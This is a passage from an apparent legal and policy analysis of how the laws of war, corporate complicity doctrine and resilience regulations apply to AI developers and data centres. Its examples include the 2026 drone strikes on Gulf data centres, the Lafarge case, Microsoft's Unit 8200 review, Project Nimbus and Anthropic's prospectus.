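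UNIDIR's position is hard to reconcile with the treaty, because a working backup is one of the "circumstances ruling at the time". But backups do not always work, as Amazon's customers in the UAE found when a second zone failed. An attacker that also planned to hit the backup could cite the advantage of the attack as a whole. A backup for a large model also needs spare chips, which the air force might not find during a war.

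Even if the building is a military objective, the law on the banks' servers inside it is disputed. Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* divides a data centre into the building, the equipment and the data, and would assess each separately. The prevailing view treats the whole building as a military objective once part of it qualifies. When an attacker cannot hit only part of a building, the United States and Israel also leave damage to its civilian contents out of the proportionality assessment, while the ICRC counts it. These two approaches could lead to different results because a drone is likely to start a fire that spreads from the air force's hall to the banks'. On the American view, Iran could have ignored damage to the civilian servers in Amazon's buildings when assessing proportionality, if those buildings were military objectives.

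The ICRC's reading is better because proportionality protects civilians who had no say in where the military put its equipment. The American approach is easier to apply, since an attacker seldom knows which server rack belongs to a bank, but an attacker has to count only the harm it can foresee.

Harm outside the building also matters. ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) counts the foreseeable effects on people who depend on a data centre for essential services. Just Security, more cautiously, notes that trouble reaching a bank account does not count unless it leads to physical harm, such as severe hunger, and that lawyers have not settled whether a loss of function counts by itself. If the building also held a hospital's patient records, and losing them would foreseeably cause deaths, the attacker would have to weigh those deaths under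 either view.

### Iran's reason for the Gulf strikes

Kahn reported that Iran's Fars News Agency said the attack on the Bahrain site was meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Taken literally, this is close to an admission of illegality, because an attacker has to identify a building's role before striking it. The wording may be a poor translation. The Intercept describes the aim as highlighting the data centres' role, which would at least imply that Iran thought it already knew their role.

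According to Abuwasel, Iranian state media gave a more specific justification, calling the sites legitimate targets because the US military used AI hosted on AWS, including Claude, for intelligence analysis and war simulations. The statement Kahn quotes does not mention Claude, so it is unclear how prominent the model was in Iran's reasoning.

Several news organisations cited by Kahn reported that Claude was used for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations during the strikes on Iran. But Claude runs in many places, and nobody has published evidence that American forces were using it in these three buildings. AWS declined to comment on Iran's claim.

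Pentagon rules also give some reason to doubt it, because they require cloud contractors to keep the Department's data in the United States or on the Department's premises unless an official authorises an exception. Just Security considers it unlikely that American forces would use Gulf servers for their most sensitive work. It adds that if they used the sites at all, they probably ran AI there instead of storing data, because nearby computers respond faster. Another possibility is that the armed forces of the UAE and Bahrain used the sites. They were fighting off Iranian missiles, and Gulf governments often require their data to stay in the country. If their air defences relied on an Amazon site, Iran would have had a much better argument for striking it, but Iran does not appear to have made that argument.

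Other experts were sceptical too. Vincent Boulanin, a researcher on military AI, told Euronews (2026) that the infrastructure was very likely purely civilian, which would make the attack unlawful. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) accepted that there is a serious case for attacking a data centre that materially supports AI targeting, but found no public proof that these sites did. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* suggested other motives, including psychological impact and a show of capability, neither of which counts as a military advantage under Article 52(2).

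On the public evidence, the strikes in the UAE look unlawful, because a commercial building is presumed civilian when its status is in doubt. Secret intelligence could change that conclusion. Bahrain may be different, because a drone hit near the data centre rather than the building itself. If Iran was aiming at something else, despite the Fars statement, the legal question would be whether the damage to the data centre was excessive.

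### Threats against named companies

On 11 March, the Tasnim news agency, which is close to the Revolutionary Guards, listed dozens of sites in the region as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure". According to The Intercept, they included data centres owned by Microsoft and Google. On 31 March, according to an article published by Georgia Tech, Iranian state media announced that Iran would target a dozen or more American companies, among them Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft and Google. Iran also claimed to have targeted Microsoft facilities, but Microsoft denied that anything had been hit. In early April, the Revolutionary Guards threatened to retaliate against the Stargate UAE campus, which OpenAI is developing with partners, if the United States attacked Iranian power plants.

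Putting a company on a list does not change what Iran may lawfully attack. Nvidia's chips may run military models, but that alone does not make its sales office in Dubai a lawful target. The threat against Stargate had even less legal basis, because it depended on what Washington might do to power stations rather than on what the campus was doing for any armed forces. Companies should still take such a list seriously, because it shows where an attacker that ignores the legal test may strike.

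SMEX, a digital-rights group based in Lebanon, argues that data centres should never be lawful targets, and urges governments, operators and tenants to take precautions. Existing law gives special protection to hospitals and some other kinds of object, but not to data centres.

By autumn, data centres were also under attack in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026) cites media reports that Russian forces had been targeting data centres in Ukraine since mid-September. In October, Ukrainian drones hit three of the six Russian data centres of Yandex, which runs a search engine and trains its own AI models. *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) states that two of the sites shut down completely and that one of the three reportedly held two supercomputers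 for training AI. To justify striking that site, Ukraine would have to show that Russian forces were using it or intended to, because the supercomputers alone would not be enough. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines the legal defences that both governments have given for their attacks.

### When an employee loses protection

Civilians are safe from deliberate attack "unless and for such time as" they directly participate in hostilities. The treaties do not define that phrase. The ICRC's guidance of 2009, which many courts and governments cite but some states dispute, requires an act to meet three criteria:

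- **Threshold of harm:** the act is likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that are protected from attack.
- **Direct causation:** the act causes that harm directly, or forms an integral part of a particular military operation that does.
- **Belligerent nexus:** the act is designed to help one party to the conflict and hurt another.

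Direct causation decides most cases involving a developer's staff. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) explains that the guidance requires harm to be caused "in one causal step". This excludes work that only builds up a party's capacity to fight, even if the party could not fight without it. A worker in a bomb factory is therefore not directly participating in hostilities, while a lookout at an ambush is. A drone strike can involve a team of direct participants, including the computer specialists who operate the aircraft and the radio operators who pass on orders.

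An engineer who keeps a general model running remains protected, because her work supports an air force in the same way as it supports a law firm and is too far removed from any particular attack. But she may work in a building that is a military objective. An attacker may lawfully strike that building if the expected civilian harm, including her death or injury, would not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

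**An engineer who tunes a model for a targeting unit** is harder to classify. If he improves its general ability to recognise tanks, he is doing something like weapons design, which the guidance treats as building capacity. If he adjusts it overnight to find a particular convoy for an attack at dawn, he has probably become part of that operation. Kalpouzos thinks that tuning how a military model classifies objects could make the data centre targetable, so the building could lose its protection from attack because of work that leaves the engineer's protection intact.

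**The engineer who answers support calls during an operation** is the hardest to classify. Restoring a failed login or fixing a fault that affects every customer is ordinary maintenance. Helping a targeting cell get coordinates for a strike due in ten minutes looks much more like the work of the drone team. The engineer may not know which kind of call it is, because the customer's work is secret. Under the ICRC's guidance, classification usually depends on the objective purpose of the act, but a civilian who is completely unaware of their part in an operation may keep protection. This matters for OpenAI because its engineers work alongside the military.

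An employee who runs a cyber operation to disable an enemy's air defences is directly participating in hostilities and loses protection from attack while doing so. If captured, they could also be prosecuted for acts that a soldier could lawfully commit, because civilians do not have a soldier's immunity. Defending a military network against an enemy can also count as direct participation, according to Greipl and colleagues, but finding software vulnerabilities and passing them to a belligerent does not.

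AI agents complicate this last case. Saito and colleagues imagine a civilian who gives a group of agents a broad goal and leaves them to choose the targets and methods. They conclude that the civilian would not meet the "one causal step" test and would therefore count as an indirect participant, like a weapons researcher. They regard this as a defect in the test, and the result would indeed be odd, since someone who lays a mine participates directly without choosing who steps on it. Employees could not safely rely on this result, because a state under attack is unlikely to accept that the person who launched the agents was a protected bystander.

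When in doubt, an attacker must presume that a civilian is not participating in hostilities. However, the four employees are hard to tell apart from a distance because they all appear to be typing.

### What a developer owes its staff and other customers

International humanitarian law binds states, and it binds company staff when they act in connection with a conflict. It generally does not bind companies directly, but states can impose duties on them through national law. In most countries, employers must also take reasonable care to keep their employees safe.

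An employer cannot meet that duty unless staff know the risks of their work. The ICRC has urged technology companies to tell employees about these risks, according to The Record, and Greipl and colleagues recommend training in the law for anyone whose work relates to a conflict. Before the work begins, a developer should also discuss with its military customer which tasks could make someone lose their protection from attack. Ideally, soldiers would do those tasks. If a support contract makes that impossible, the developer should use informed volunteers and keep them away from its general offices.

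Separation protects everyone else. Just Security describes three ways in which armed forces can do it:

- They can avoid commercial data centres altogether. South Korea built its own centre for defence documents and plans, and a North Korean attack on it in 2017 did not affect civilian services.
- They can use separate buildings or modules. Amazon makes self-contained data centres for the Pentagon that can operate in remote places.
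- If they have to share a building, they can choose one without critical civilian services such as hospitals and banks.

The legal duty falls on the state, but a developer can make it easier to meet. The developer can choose which sites serve military customers, keep commercial requests off the machines that serve them, and ask the cloud provider who else uses the building.

Abuwasel found that many companies hit by the Gulf outages had little business in the region and did not know their work ran there. A developer should therefore tell customers where it processes their requests, let them choose another region, and warn them if a site also serves armed forces. Secrecy rules may prevent it from confirming a particular military use, but it could offer some sites where it promises to run no military work. It can promise this only for its own customers, because even cloud providers often cannot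 tell what their tenants are doing.

### Does separation paint a target?

Separating military work from civilian work shows an enemy where to aim. The Intercept notes that companies are reluctant to reveal the location of their Pentagon-only data centres for this reason. A military data centre also has a weaker claim to protection than a mixed one, since few civilians depend on it. Greipl and colleagues acknowledge that separation is sometimes technically impossible and that companies may resist the cost, and Israel has argued that commercial clouds provide computing capabilities that its own data centres cannot.

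The first objection would also justify hiding soldiers among civilians. A military site is a lawful target wherever it is, and putting it beside a bank's servers shifts part of the risk to people who never agreed to it. Separating military servers from civilian ones does not require disclosing where the military ones are, and a state can defend a few military sites more easily than every commercial one.

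The objection about feasibility is stronger, but the duty already allows for it, because states have to do only what is practicable, taking military needs into account. A government that cannot build its own data centres this year may still be able to keep its targeting software out of a data centre that runs hospital systems. It will have more options if it decides before a war, when there is time to order chips and build another data hall.

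Separation works best against an attacker that obeys the law or wants to cause military damage. It would have done little to stop Iran if its aim was to frighten investors. The kind of separation also matters. Separate accounts and encryption on shared machines can limit the effects of a cyberattack, but they would not protect a bank's data from a drone strike.

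## Responsibility for what a customer does in war

An engineer can share responsibility for a war crime that their work helped a customer commit, even if the work is too far from the fighting to count as direct participation in hostilities. An engineer or executive who helps with someone else's crime can go to prison for complicity, and the company may have to pay the victims under civil law. Human rights due diligence, which means checking whether a business harms people and acting on the results, is mostly voluntary but covers far more conduct than criminal or civil law. These standards are separate, so a company can owe victims money without having committed a crime, or fail at due diligence without owing anyone money.

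### Knowing about a crime and intending it

In a complicity case, prosecutors have to prove that somebody else committed a crime, that the accomplice contributed to it, and that the accomplice had the required state of mind. Courts disagree most about the state of mind.

Suppose a developer's sales director learns that an army unit uses the company's model to match prisoners' names against a list of people it executes. She is appalled, but renews the contract because the company needs the revenue. She knows that the renewal helps the unit commit a crime, but she does not intend it to.

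| Law | Who can be guilty | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|
| Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals | Individuals | Knowledge that the help assists the crime |
| ICC, Article 25(3)(c) | Individuals | Helping "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime |
| ICC, Article 25(3)(d), on crimes by a group with a common purpose | Individuals | An intentional contribution, made either to further the group's criminal activity or purpose, or knowing that it intends the crime |
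| French criminal law | Individuals and companies | Knowledge of the crime, and that the help facilitates it |

The UN tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda could have convicted the director if her help had a substantial effect on the executions. The Rome Statute, which created the ICC, is stricter because it has a purpose requirement, which comes from the US Model Penal Code according to Case Matrix Network. Read literally, Article 25(3)(c) would not cover someone who wanted only revenue. But in *Scheffer Talisman Brief*, Scheffer (2026) considered the wording ambiguous and argued that knowledge could be enough. Just Security's *Toward a Harmonized Test for Complicity of Corporate Officials* likewise found recent ICC decisions moving towards a common standard in customary law.

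This dispute may matter little in practice. Rethinking SLIC's *An arms trade case at the International Criminal Court* points out that commentators often overlook paragraph (d). Under that paragraph, knowledge of the group's intention can be enough, as the text in University of Nottingham's *Common purpose* confirms. A unit that plans executions together is a group with a common purpose, and the director knew what the unit intended.

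A supplier is rarely responsible for an army's crimes merely because it knows the army sometimes breaks the law. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg convicted Bruno Tesch, whose firm had supplied the SS with Zyklon B, a pesticide ordinarily used against lice. The case depended on evidence that Tesch knew the SS was killing people with it. The court acquitted the firm's technician, who had no influence over sales.

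Armies use the same supplies for lawful fighting and for crimes. In 2013, appeals judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal acquitted General Momčilo Perišić because his aid to the Bosnian Serb army was not specifically directed at its crimes. In January 2014, other appeals judges at the tribunal ruled that a conviction does not require specific direction, which made it easier to convict a supplier who knows about the crimes.

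### Lafarge's payments in Syria

The French company Lafarge ran a cement plant at Jalabiya in northern Syria through a subsidiary. It moved its foreign managers out in 2012, but its Syrian employees kept the plant running as armed groups fought over the area. The company paid nearly €5.6 million to Islamic State and two other groups in 2013 and 2014, according to *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026).

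French investigating judges charged Lafarge with complicity in crimes against humanity in 2018. An appeals court dismissed the charge the next year because Lafarge had paid to keep its plant open, not to support Islamic State's crimes. On 7 September 2021, the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, overturned that ruling. It held that acting "with a view to pursuing a commercial activity" is a motive and does not affect intent (translation from Opinio Juris, *Multinational Lafarge Facing Unprecedented Charges for International Crimes*, 2022). The UN Office on Drugs and Crime's summary describes knowledge as both necessary and sufficient.

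On 13 April 2026 a Paris court convicted Lafarge on different charges, financing terrorism and violating sanctions. The court fined the company the maximum of €1.125 million for the financing, and a further €4.57 million that it must pay jointly with four former executives. Bruno Lafont, the former chief executive, received six years in prison. The defendants claimed the armed groups had extorted the money, but the judges found that Lafarge had "full decision-making autonomy" and could have closed the plant. Lafarge and eight co-defendants have appealed, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Lafarge and former CEO appeal conviction for financing armed groups in Syria* (2026). The investigation into complicity in crimes against humanity was still open at the time of the verdict.

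A developer could not rely on its commercial motive in a French court either. The finding about autonomy may also matter, because a company can argue that it had no choice about filling a rated order, but not that it had no choice when it agreed to give up its right to suspend a customer.

Prosecutors would find it much harder to prove knowledge against a developer that supplied an army than against Lafarge. The Court of Cassation could infer Lafarge's knowledge from its repeated payments to an organisation whose activities were notoriously criminal. A national army also does many lawful things, so prosecutors would need evidence connecting the model to particular crimes.

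### Civil claims in American courts

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under the Anti-Terrorism Act, which allows claims against anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to such an attack. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. The companies knew that Islamic State used their platforms, but they had offered it the same service as everyone else, and the connection with the attack was too remote. The Court did not rule out liability for a supplier that helps in an unusual way or sells something especially dangerous.

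That reasoning favours a developer whose model is available to any customer, but is much less useful to one that adapts a model for a particular violent task. The Act rarely applies to a military customer, because the attack must come from an organisation that the United States has designated as terrorist. Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which have that designation, are an exception.

The plaintiffs in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al.* (2026) described much closer cooperation. They belong to Falun Gong, a religious movement that China has persecuted. They alleged that Cisco's engineers in California had designed a system to help the Chinese authorities find Falun Gong members, and that officials then tortured those members. They sued under the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which gives federal courts jurisdiction over some violations of international law.

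On 23 June 2026 the Court ruled against them by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that courts may not create new rights to sue under the statute, because that power belongs to Congress. People might still be able to sue, but only over the three wrongs recognised in the eighteenth century: piracy, violating safe conducts and infringing the rights of ambassadors. The Court also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act does not cover people who merely aid torture.

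The ruling removes a way to sue, but the Court did not decide whether Cisco had done what the plaintiffs alleged, or whether building such a system would make a company complicit. Losing that option matters a great deal in practice because, as Barrett noted, many earlier plaintiffs had obtained large settlements without winning a final judgment. Foreign victims can still try an ordinary negligence claim under state law or sue in another country, although American courts are reluctant to judge military decisions.

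### What heightened due diligence adds

The Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, distinguish between causing harm, contributing to it, and being directly linked to it through a customer or other business partner. Open MIC's *Microsoft's 2023 HRIA Misses the Mark on Expectations for the Tech Sector* criticised Microsoft's outside assessors for ignoring the latest guidance on how these categories apply when a customer misuses technology.

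A developer that itself runs an unlawful surveillance operation causes the harm. One that adapts a model for a customer's operation probably contributes to the harm. If a police force misuses a developer's ordinary chatbot, the developer may only be linked to the harm. A developer that causes or contributes to harm should stop and help to repair the damage. One that is only linked to it should use its influence over the customer, and consider ending the relationship if that fails.

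Ordinary due diligence has four steps: assess the risks, act on the findings, track the results, and report on them. Heightened due diligence, which a UN working group set out in 2020, adds an analysis of the conflict. The company should find out who is fighting, how its product might affect them, and whether the customer follows international humanitarian law. It should also reassess as events change and plan an exit that does not cause further harm. For example, a company that supplies a translation model might test how often the model makes mistakes as part of ordinary due diligence. Under heightened due diligence, it would also find out whether an army uses the translations to choose targets, and who reviews them before an attack.

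The Principles are not legally binding, though Google and Microsoft say they follow them. A 2024 EU directive will require the largest companies to carry out due diligence, but its rules on what happens after a sale cover distribution, transport and storage, not how a customer uses a product. Investors can apply some pressure. In 2025 shareholders of Google's parent, Alphabet, proposed an independent audit of how the company checks for military misuse of its products, but the board recommended voting against it.

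### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In May 2025, after employees complained, Microsoft (2025) said its reviews had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Microsoft's cloud or AI services to harm people in Gaza. The company acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or in the Israeli government's cloud, which other companies supplied.

On 6 August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store and process Palestinians' phone calls. The system reportedly recorded millions of calls a day, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026). Leaked documents mentioned 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on Azure servers in the Netherlands, though some of it may not have belonged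 to Unit 8200. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the military used the calls to prepare airstrikes.

Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September, 50 days after the article, it disabled some storage and AI services for a unit within the Israeli defence ministry. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the article, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. The investigators relied on Microsoft's own financial records, documents and messages, and never opened the customer's files. Smith said the Guardian had sources with information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

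These records could show how much storage the ministry used and where, but not what the calls contained or whether anyone used them to choose a target. The evidence was enough for Microsoft to enforce its contractual ban on mass surveillance. It does not establish complicity in a war crime, and the Rome Statute does not list mass surveillance as one.

Microsoft kept supplying other services, including cybersecurity. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) treated the suspension as important but pressed the company to go further. Sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, so the surveillance may have continued without Microsoft.

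Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026). Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* did not change the findings. It says Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms, but does not say how the ministry responded. Microsoft promised stricter checks before national security contracts, clearer triggers for extra due diligence in conflict areas, and an anonymous channel for employees' concerns.

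One source told +972 and Local Call that Israeli military personnel often spent only about 20 seconds checking a person whom a targeting system called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant. The military disputes such reports and says these systems help analysts and do not replace human decisions.

### The terms of Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon may be less free to withdraw. In 2021 they won Project Nimbus, a contract to supply cloud services to the Israeli government, including its defence ministry. Leaked documents described in The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink* indicate that neither company may restrict Israel's access as Microsoft did, even if its policies change. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Guardian, reported that the companies cannot suspend service even for a breach of their terms of use. It also described a secret signal for when a foreign court obtains Israeli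 data, in which a company that may not legally reveal the country involved must pay Israel 100,000 shekels within 24 hours.

Google knew about many of the limits on its control before it signed the contract. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn't Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) quoted an internal report warning that Google would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used its software. Israeli customers could use the services for anything that did not break the laws applying to them. A consultancy hired by Google recommended withholding AI tools from the military, but Google later made all of its AI tools available to Israeli government customers, including the defence ministry. According to a second internal report, Israel could extend the contract to as long as 23 years.

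Google answered that it had been "very clear about the Nimbus contract" and its governing policies. It has long maintained that the contract is not aimed at classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. But The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) reported that Google's general terms of service do not cover Nimbus, and Israel's finance ministry confirmed that the amended terms are confidential. When reporters asked a ministry lawyer whether a company could end the service, he replied, "According to the tender requirements, the answer is no." According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Google and Amazon* (2026), Amazon ignored the digital-rights group's letters about the project, and Google promised answers but gave no substantive ones.

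Without the full contract, outsiders cannot check whether it has an exception for serious crimes. But no contract can make complicity lawful, so an executive who knew that a service was helping a customer commit war crimes could not rely on a clause that forbade suspending the service.

### Three developers

A developer might sell general access to its model to customers that include a defence ministry, which uses it for many office tasks. If one officer secretly used the model to plan an unlawful attack and the developer did not know, the developer would not be complicit under any of the criminal rules, and *Taamneh* would help it in an American civil case. Under the Guiding Principles, it should still have considered what a ministry at war might do with the model. A reasonable effort would concentrate on government accounts in conflict areas, not on every subscriber.

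A developer that tunes a model for target selection can no longer describe its product as a neutral service offered to everyone, and any harm is easier to foresee. But choosing targets is a normal part of lawful warfare, and an honest mistake is not a war crime even when civilians die. Criminal liability would depend on what the developer knew about the conduct of the military unit using the model. If engineers learned that commanders were deliberately attacking civilians and kept improving the model for them, they would be at serious risk of liability under a knowledge standard. The developer should begin heightened due diligence well before that, starting by checking the model's error rate and how much time officers have to review its suggestions.

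**A developer sees evidence of abuse and continues.** A developer must investigate a serious allegation against a customer, even though an anonymous allegation does not prove a crime. If it then receives reliable evidence that a unit is using its model to commit war crimes, it can no longer claim ignorance about later deliveries. French prosecutors would not need to show that the developer shared the unit's aims. Article 25(3)(d) could apply to its executives. Under the Guiding Principles, the developer should stop the service that contributes to the abuse. Yet a foreign victim could not sue it under the Alien Tort Statute, even if it had designed the system to enable the abuse.

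### When secrecy hides the facts

All three standards depend partly on what the developer can find out, and classified work can hide the relevant facts. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov. Google's internal report described a team of Israeli employees with security clearances who would receive information they could not share with the company. Microsoft is reviewing its oversight of clearances. According to The Decoder, the Israeli newspaper Globes reported that Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about the defence ministry's use of Microsoft's systems.

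Radeljić (2026), in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, argues that AI targeting divides responsibility among designers, engineers, military controllers and political leaders, so that nobody is fully responsible for the act. Criminal law can partly deal with this, because several people can each be guilty of the same crime. Secrecy is a harder problem because it also divides knowledge. An engineer may know that the model often misidentifies civilians, a colleague with a clearance may know how the army uses it, and the executive who could stop the service may know neither.

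Companies have an incentive not to investigate how a customer uses their products, because what they learn may make them criminally liable if they keep supplying the customer. But ignorance is not a complete defence. Many legal systems treat deliberate blindness as knowledge, and a negligence claim can rest on what a company should have known. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute, told The Intercept that Google's acceptance of a contract it could not monitor "flies against the whole idea of due diligence". A written warning like the one Google received also makes it harder to argue that nobody foresaw abuse.

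A developer can reduce the problem without reading secret files. Microsoft learned a lot from its own business records, and a developer that runs the model itself could check for sudden increases in use or services that do not fit the customer's stated purpose. These checks do not work on a closed network, but the customer could let an independent reviewer with a security clearance inspect the system and tell the developer only whether the customer had kept to the agreed uses. That would protect operational secrets, but the developer's executives could not verify the answer, and the reviewer would see only what the customer chose to show.

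When a customer refuses even this, the developer has to do most of its vetting before the sale. It can study the customer's public record, ask which kind of unit will use the model, and assume the customer will use every capability it receives. An office assistant for a defence ministry might pass this vetting, but a model tuned to choose targets for a force with a credible record of attacking civilians would not, because the developer could neither detect nor stop the most likely abuse.

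## Planning for a conflict before it comes

Several preparations, including vetting customers before a sale, are easy in peacetime and very hard once a conflict has begun. The law requires some of them, mainly from banks, essential services and companies that sell shares to the public. A frontier developer can legally skip most of the others, although its customers may insist on them.

### Continuity duties in Europe

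The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to plan for the loss of a technology supplier. Firms pass part of this duty to the supplier by contract. Every such contract must state where the supplier will process data and let the firm recover its data if the service ends. If the service supports a critical or important function, such as payments, the contract must also require the supplier to test its contingency plans and keep providing the service for a transition period while the firm moves elsewhere. The firm must also have a tested exit plan for these services.

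A developer whose model drafts a bank's marketing emails will therefore face fairly light terms, while one whose model screens payments for fraud will probably face the full set. European regulators directly supervise only the suppliers they designate as critical. Their first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

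The transition period is of little use if the supplier's own government forbids the supplier to continue the service. When the US Commerce Department restricted two Claude models in June 2026, Anthropic switched them off the same night, and no European contract could have kept them running. A bank that depends on an American model should therefore have an exit plan that works even if it loses access overnight. Under DORA, banks must plan for a supplier's failure, and after June a bank would struggle to argue that it had no reason to consider a failure caused by government restrictions.

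NIS2, an EU directive, applies to energy, transport, health and other essential services, and to cloud and data-centre companies. Organisations it covers must prepare for physical dangers as well as hacking, keep backups, plan for recovery and check their suppliers' security. After a significant incident, they must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72. The directive doesn't list AI developers, but one that sells online access to a model might count as a cloud provider.

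Both laws require an ordinary company to assess the danger and plan for it, but leave most of the expensive choices to its judgement. Neither specifically requires it to rent a second region or keep a second model supplier.

### Incident reports under state AI laws

California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours, according to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026).

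Both laws deal with dangers from the model itself, so a bombed data centre or an export order would not normally require a report. Under California's definition, the theft of a model's weights, a likely event in wartime, generally counts only if it leads to death or injury. A developer that lost its weights to a hostile state would have good reason to tell the federal government at once, but SB 53 might not require it to tell California.

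### What listed companies owe investors

American securities law requires a company to disclose material risks, but not to reduce them. A prospectus must describe what makes the shares risky, and later reports must update that description. Companies must also report certain events within four business days. These include a cyberattack the company considers material, but it is much less clear that they include a drone strike.

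An event that matters little to a company's investors can ruin one of its customers. The Gulf strikes cost Amazon about $150 million in customer credits, according to Yahoo Finance's *Amazon loses $150M after drones hit its data centers*. That is about 0.02 per cent of Amazon's 2025 revenue. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that Amazon announced the strikes in a post that warned of a "prolonged" recovery. For a customer with no other copy of its records, that post mattered far more than anything in Amazon's accounts.

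A company also may not describe an event as merely possible when it has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company over risk warnings that did not mention a security flaw the company already knew about.

Delaware law comes closer to requiring preparation. Directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor the central risks of the business. In 2019 the state's highest court let shareholders sue the directors of an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. But that case concerned compliance with safety law, and courts rarely hold directors liable for misjudging an ordinary business risk. Directors who discussed a blockade of Taiwan and decided to do nothing would probably not be liable.

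### The risks Anthropic named and the steps it took

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Its risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Some of the warnings are standard. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) noted that government contractors routinely warn about policy changes. Anthropic went further, telling investors that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

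*The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) gives the fullest account of the warnings about conflict. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) covers the Pentagon's designation. The table compares these warnings with steps the company is known to have taken, whether or not it described them to investors.

| Risk | What Anthropic warned | What it has done |
|---|---|---|
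| Government designation | Harm to its reputation; customers may delay purchases or demand extra contract protections | Sued, and offered to keep supplying the military during a transition |
| Export controls | The June restrictions could return, last longer or cover more models; its compliance measures have not always worked | Reported its own violations to the government and restored access once the controls ended |
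| Dealings with China | New rules could limit which customers it may serve | Barred majority-Chinese-owned companies in 2025 |
| Chips from Taiwan | A war or blockade could severely disrupt supply for years | Spread its computing over several cloud companies |

Most of these steps respond to problems that had already occurred. The step against the Taiwan risk, using several clouds, is the weakest because Amazon, Google and Nvidia all rely on TSMC for their main AI chips. It protects Anthropic if one cloud fails or raises its prices, but does little if Taiwan stops shipping chips. *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center* (Chen, 2026) described the company's capacity as dependent on a small group of chip and memory suppliers, mostly in East Asia.

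A prospectus does not fully describe how a company has prepared for a conflict, because publishing a detailed plan could help an attacker or a competitor. Regulators do not check the plan either. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not judged the document's accuracy or adequacy.

Cerebras, a listed American company that makes AI chips and rents out computing power, warned investors more concretely in a 2026 quarterly report that failures by its data-centre providers "may not excuse our service level and delivery obligations to our customers". OpenAI, its largest new customer, can end part or all of their agreement after enough failures. The report also listed conflicts in the Middle East among the causes of unstable power supplies and prices.

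Cerebras depends unusually heavily on the Gulf. One customer in the UAE provided 62 per cent of its sales in 2025 and another provided 24 per cent, according to Fortune (2026). An American export order, an Iranian strike or a payment dispute in one country could therefore have threatened most of its revenue. The OpenAI agreement should reduce that dependence, but it replaces part of it with dependence on OpenAI.

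### Matching each measure to a failure

Keeping a copy of data in a second region protects a company against losing everything stored in the first, as happened to some AWS customers in the Gulf who lost their records permanently. The second region has to be outside the same conflict. A company that had backed up data stored in the UAE to Bahrain would have had both copies in places that Iran attacked. Companies also have to practise restoring their data, because an untested backup may be incomplete.

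If a localisation law forbids storing copies of data abroad, a company can ask the regulator for permission in advance. The permission should specify which data may leave the country, who can order the transfer, who holds the encryption keys, and when the copies must come back. If the regulator refuses, the company needs a second site inside the country, as far as possible from the first.

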